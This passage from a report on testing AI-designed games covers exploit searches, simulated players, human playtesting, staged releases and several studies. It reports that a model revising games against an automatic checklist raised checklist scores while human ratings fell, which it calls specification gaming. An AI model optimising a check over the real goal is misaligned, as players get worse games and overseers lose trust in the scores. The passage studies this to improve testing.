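| 2. Search for specific exploits | Shortcuts and strategies that win too easily | Tested on other games, but its use here is an inference |
| 3. Vary the simulated players | Results that depend on one style or level of skill | Partly tested on AI-designed games |
| 4. Play fresh games after tuning | Rulesets that looked balanced by luck | Tested on automatically tuned rules |
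| 5. Let people play | Dull, confusing or unfair play | Tested on AI-designed games |
| 6. Release in stages | Rare exploits and faults that need many players | Inference |

In *Pharos Night* (2026), a language model creates cards while people play, but for each effect it can only choose among five strength levels, such as "low" or "medium", whose values the designers set in advance. This prevents a single card from doing absurd damage, but it does not limit what several cards do together. If five cards each double an attack, the total is 32 times the original. The game could also cap the total damage in a turn and the number of times an effect can repeat. Such caps would not prevent a strategy that is only slightly too strong, and strict ones would remove combinations that players would enjoy discovering.

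In the second step, testers use the written intentions to decide what to look for. A search can try to win before the third turn or to reach an exit without crossing the bridge, as in the tool that Majercik and colleagues built for obstacle courses. For cards, testers can use restricted play to measure how much worse a player does when a suspicious card or pair is banned. The main weakness of this step is that a search can miss an exploit. After a repair, testers should search again instead of asking an AI judge whether the problem is gone.

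The players in the third step should differ in skill, style and, if possible, underlying model. In *Recursive Game Creator*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) have an AI system write many small programs that play a game with different strategies and attitudes to risk. These programs run quickly and can show whether stronger play leads to better results. The researchers acknowledge that these programs do not represent the whole human population.

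Cheng compared *PlayCraft* with an adapted version of this approach. When the adapted version guided the revisions, medium players had a learning gain of 16.2, about half the gain with *PlayCraft*. But the final test used the same kind of players that had guided *PlayCraft*'s revisions, which probably gave it an advantage. A test with people or a different family of models would be fairer. Using several model families may reduce blind spots, but this is an inference, since these studies do not measure how much it helps.

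Testing tuned rules in new games protects against rules that fit noise, as it did when *RuleSmith* found a ruleset with a misleading loss of zero. This test takes few resources and should follow every round of tuning. It fails when the same players are used for both tuning and the final test, because they will miss the same strategies in the new games.

The evidence for human play is stronger. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra revise 15 games over three rounds, using two different sets of software tools. In one version of the experiment, the model received the results of the automatic checklist. In another, it received players' ratings and comments. The table gives the average change in each score, out of 100:

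| Feedback | Checklist score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checklist | +4.0 | −3.4 |
| Players | +2.9 | +5.1 |

Revising the games to satisfy the checklist made them worse for people, which is another case of specification gaming. The table probably overstates the benefit of player feedback, because some players rated games they had helped improve. When the researchers excluded those ratings, the advantage of player feedback over the checklist fell from 8.9 to 3.7 points with one set of tools and from 7.9 to 5.0 with the other.

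Zhou and colleagues also trained an AI reviewer on human ratings. On new games, its scores were off by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 24.8 for GPT-6 Astra without this training. But when people clearly preferred one of two games, the reviewer picked that game 77.4 percent of the time, only slightly more often than Astra (76.3 percent). Training had mostly taught it how harshly people score rather than which games they like. Such a reviewer could help decide which games people should try first, but it should not replace human testers.

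Human testers need time to learn each game, so they can't test thousands of them. The earlier steps should leave fewer games to test. Agents can also take over routine checks, as *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* recommends, so that people can concentrate on taste and on improving the game. Even long tests with a small group of people will miss most rare exploits.

The last step is to release new content to a small share of players, watch the results and expand the release only if nothing goes wrong. Some development systems can already return to an earlier version. Chen and colleagues compare each new version with the previous one and keep whichever seems better, while *RSIGame* (2026) saves the best version and checks whether later ones are worse. Extending this approach to public releases of AI-designed content is an inference, but Frontier's quick removal of NPC upgrades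 in *Elite Dangerous* shows why being able to withdraw a change is useful.

The studio should record the exact rules, the model and instructions that produced them, and enough of each match to replay it. Otherwise, it may be unable to tell whether a problem came from a new card, an old card that became stronger in combination, or a change in the players. A staged release still exposes some players to any fault, and a small first group may not find it.

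Developers who withdraw a faulty training environment also need a copy of the agent saved before it trained there, because fixing the environment does not remove what the agent has learned.
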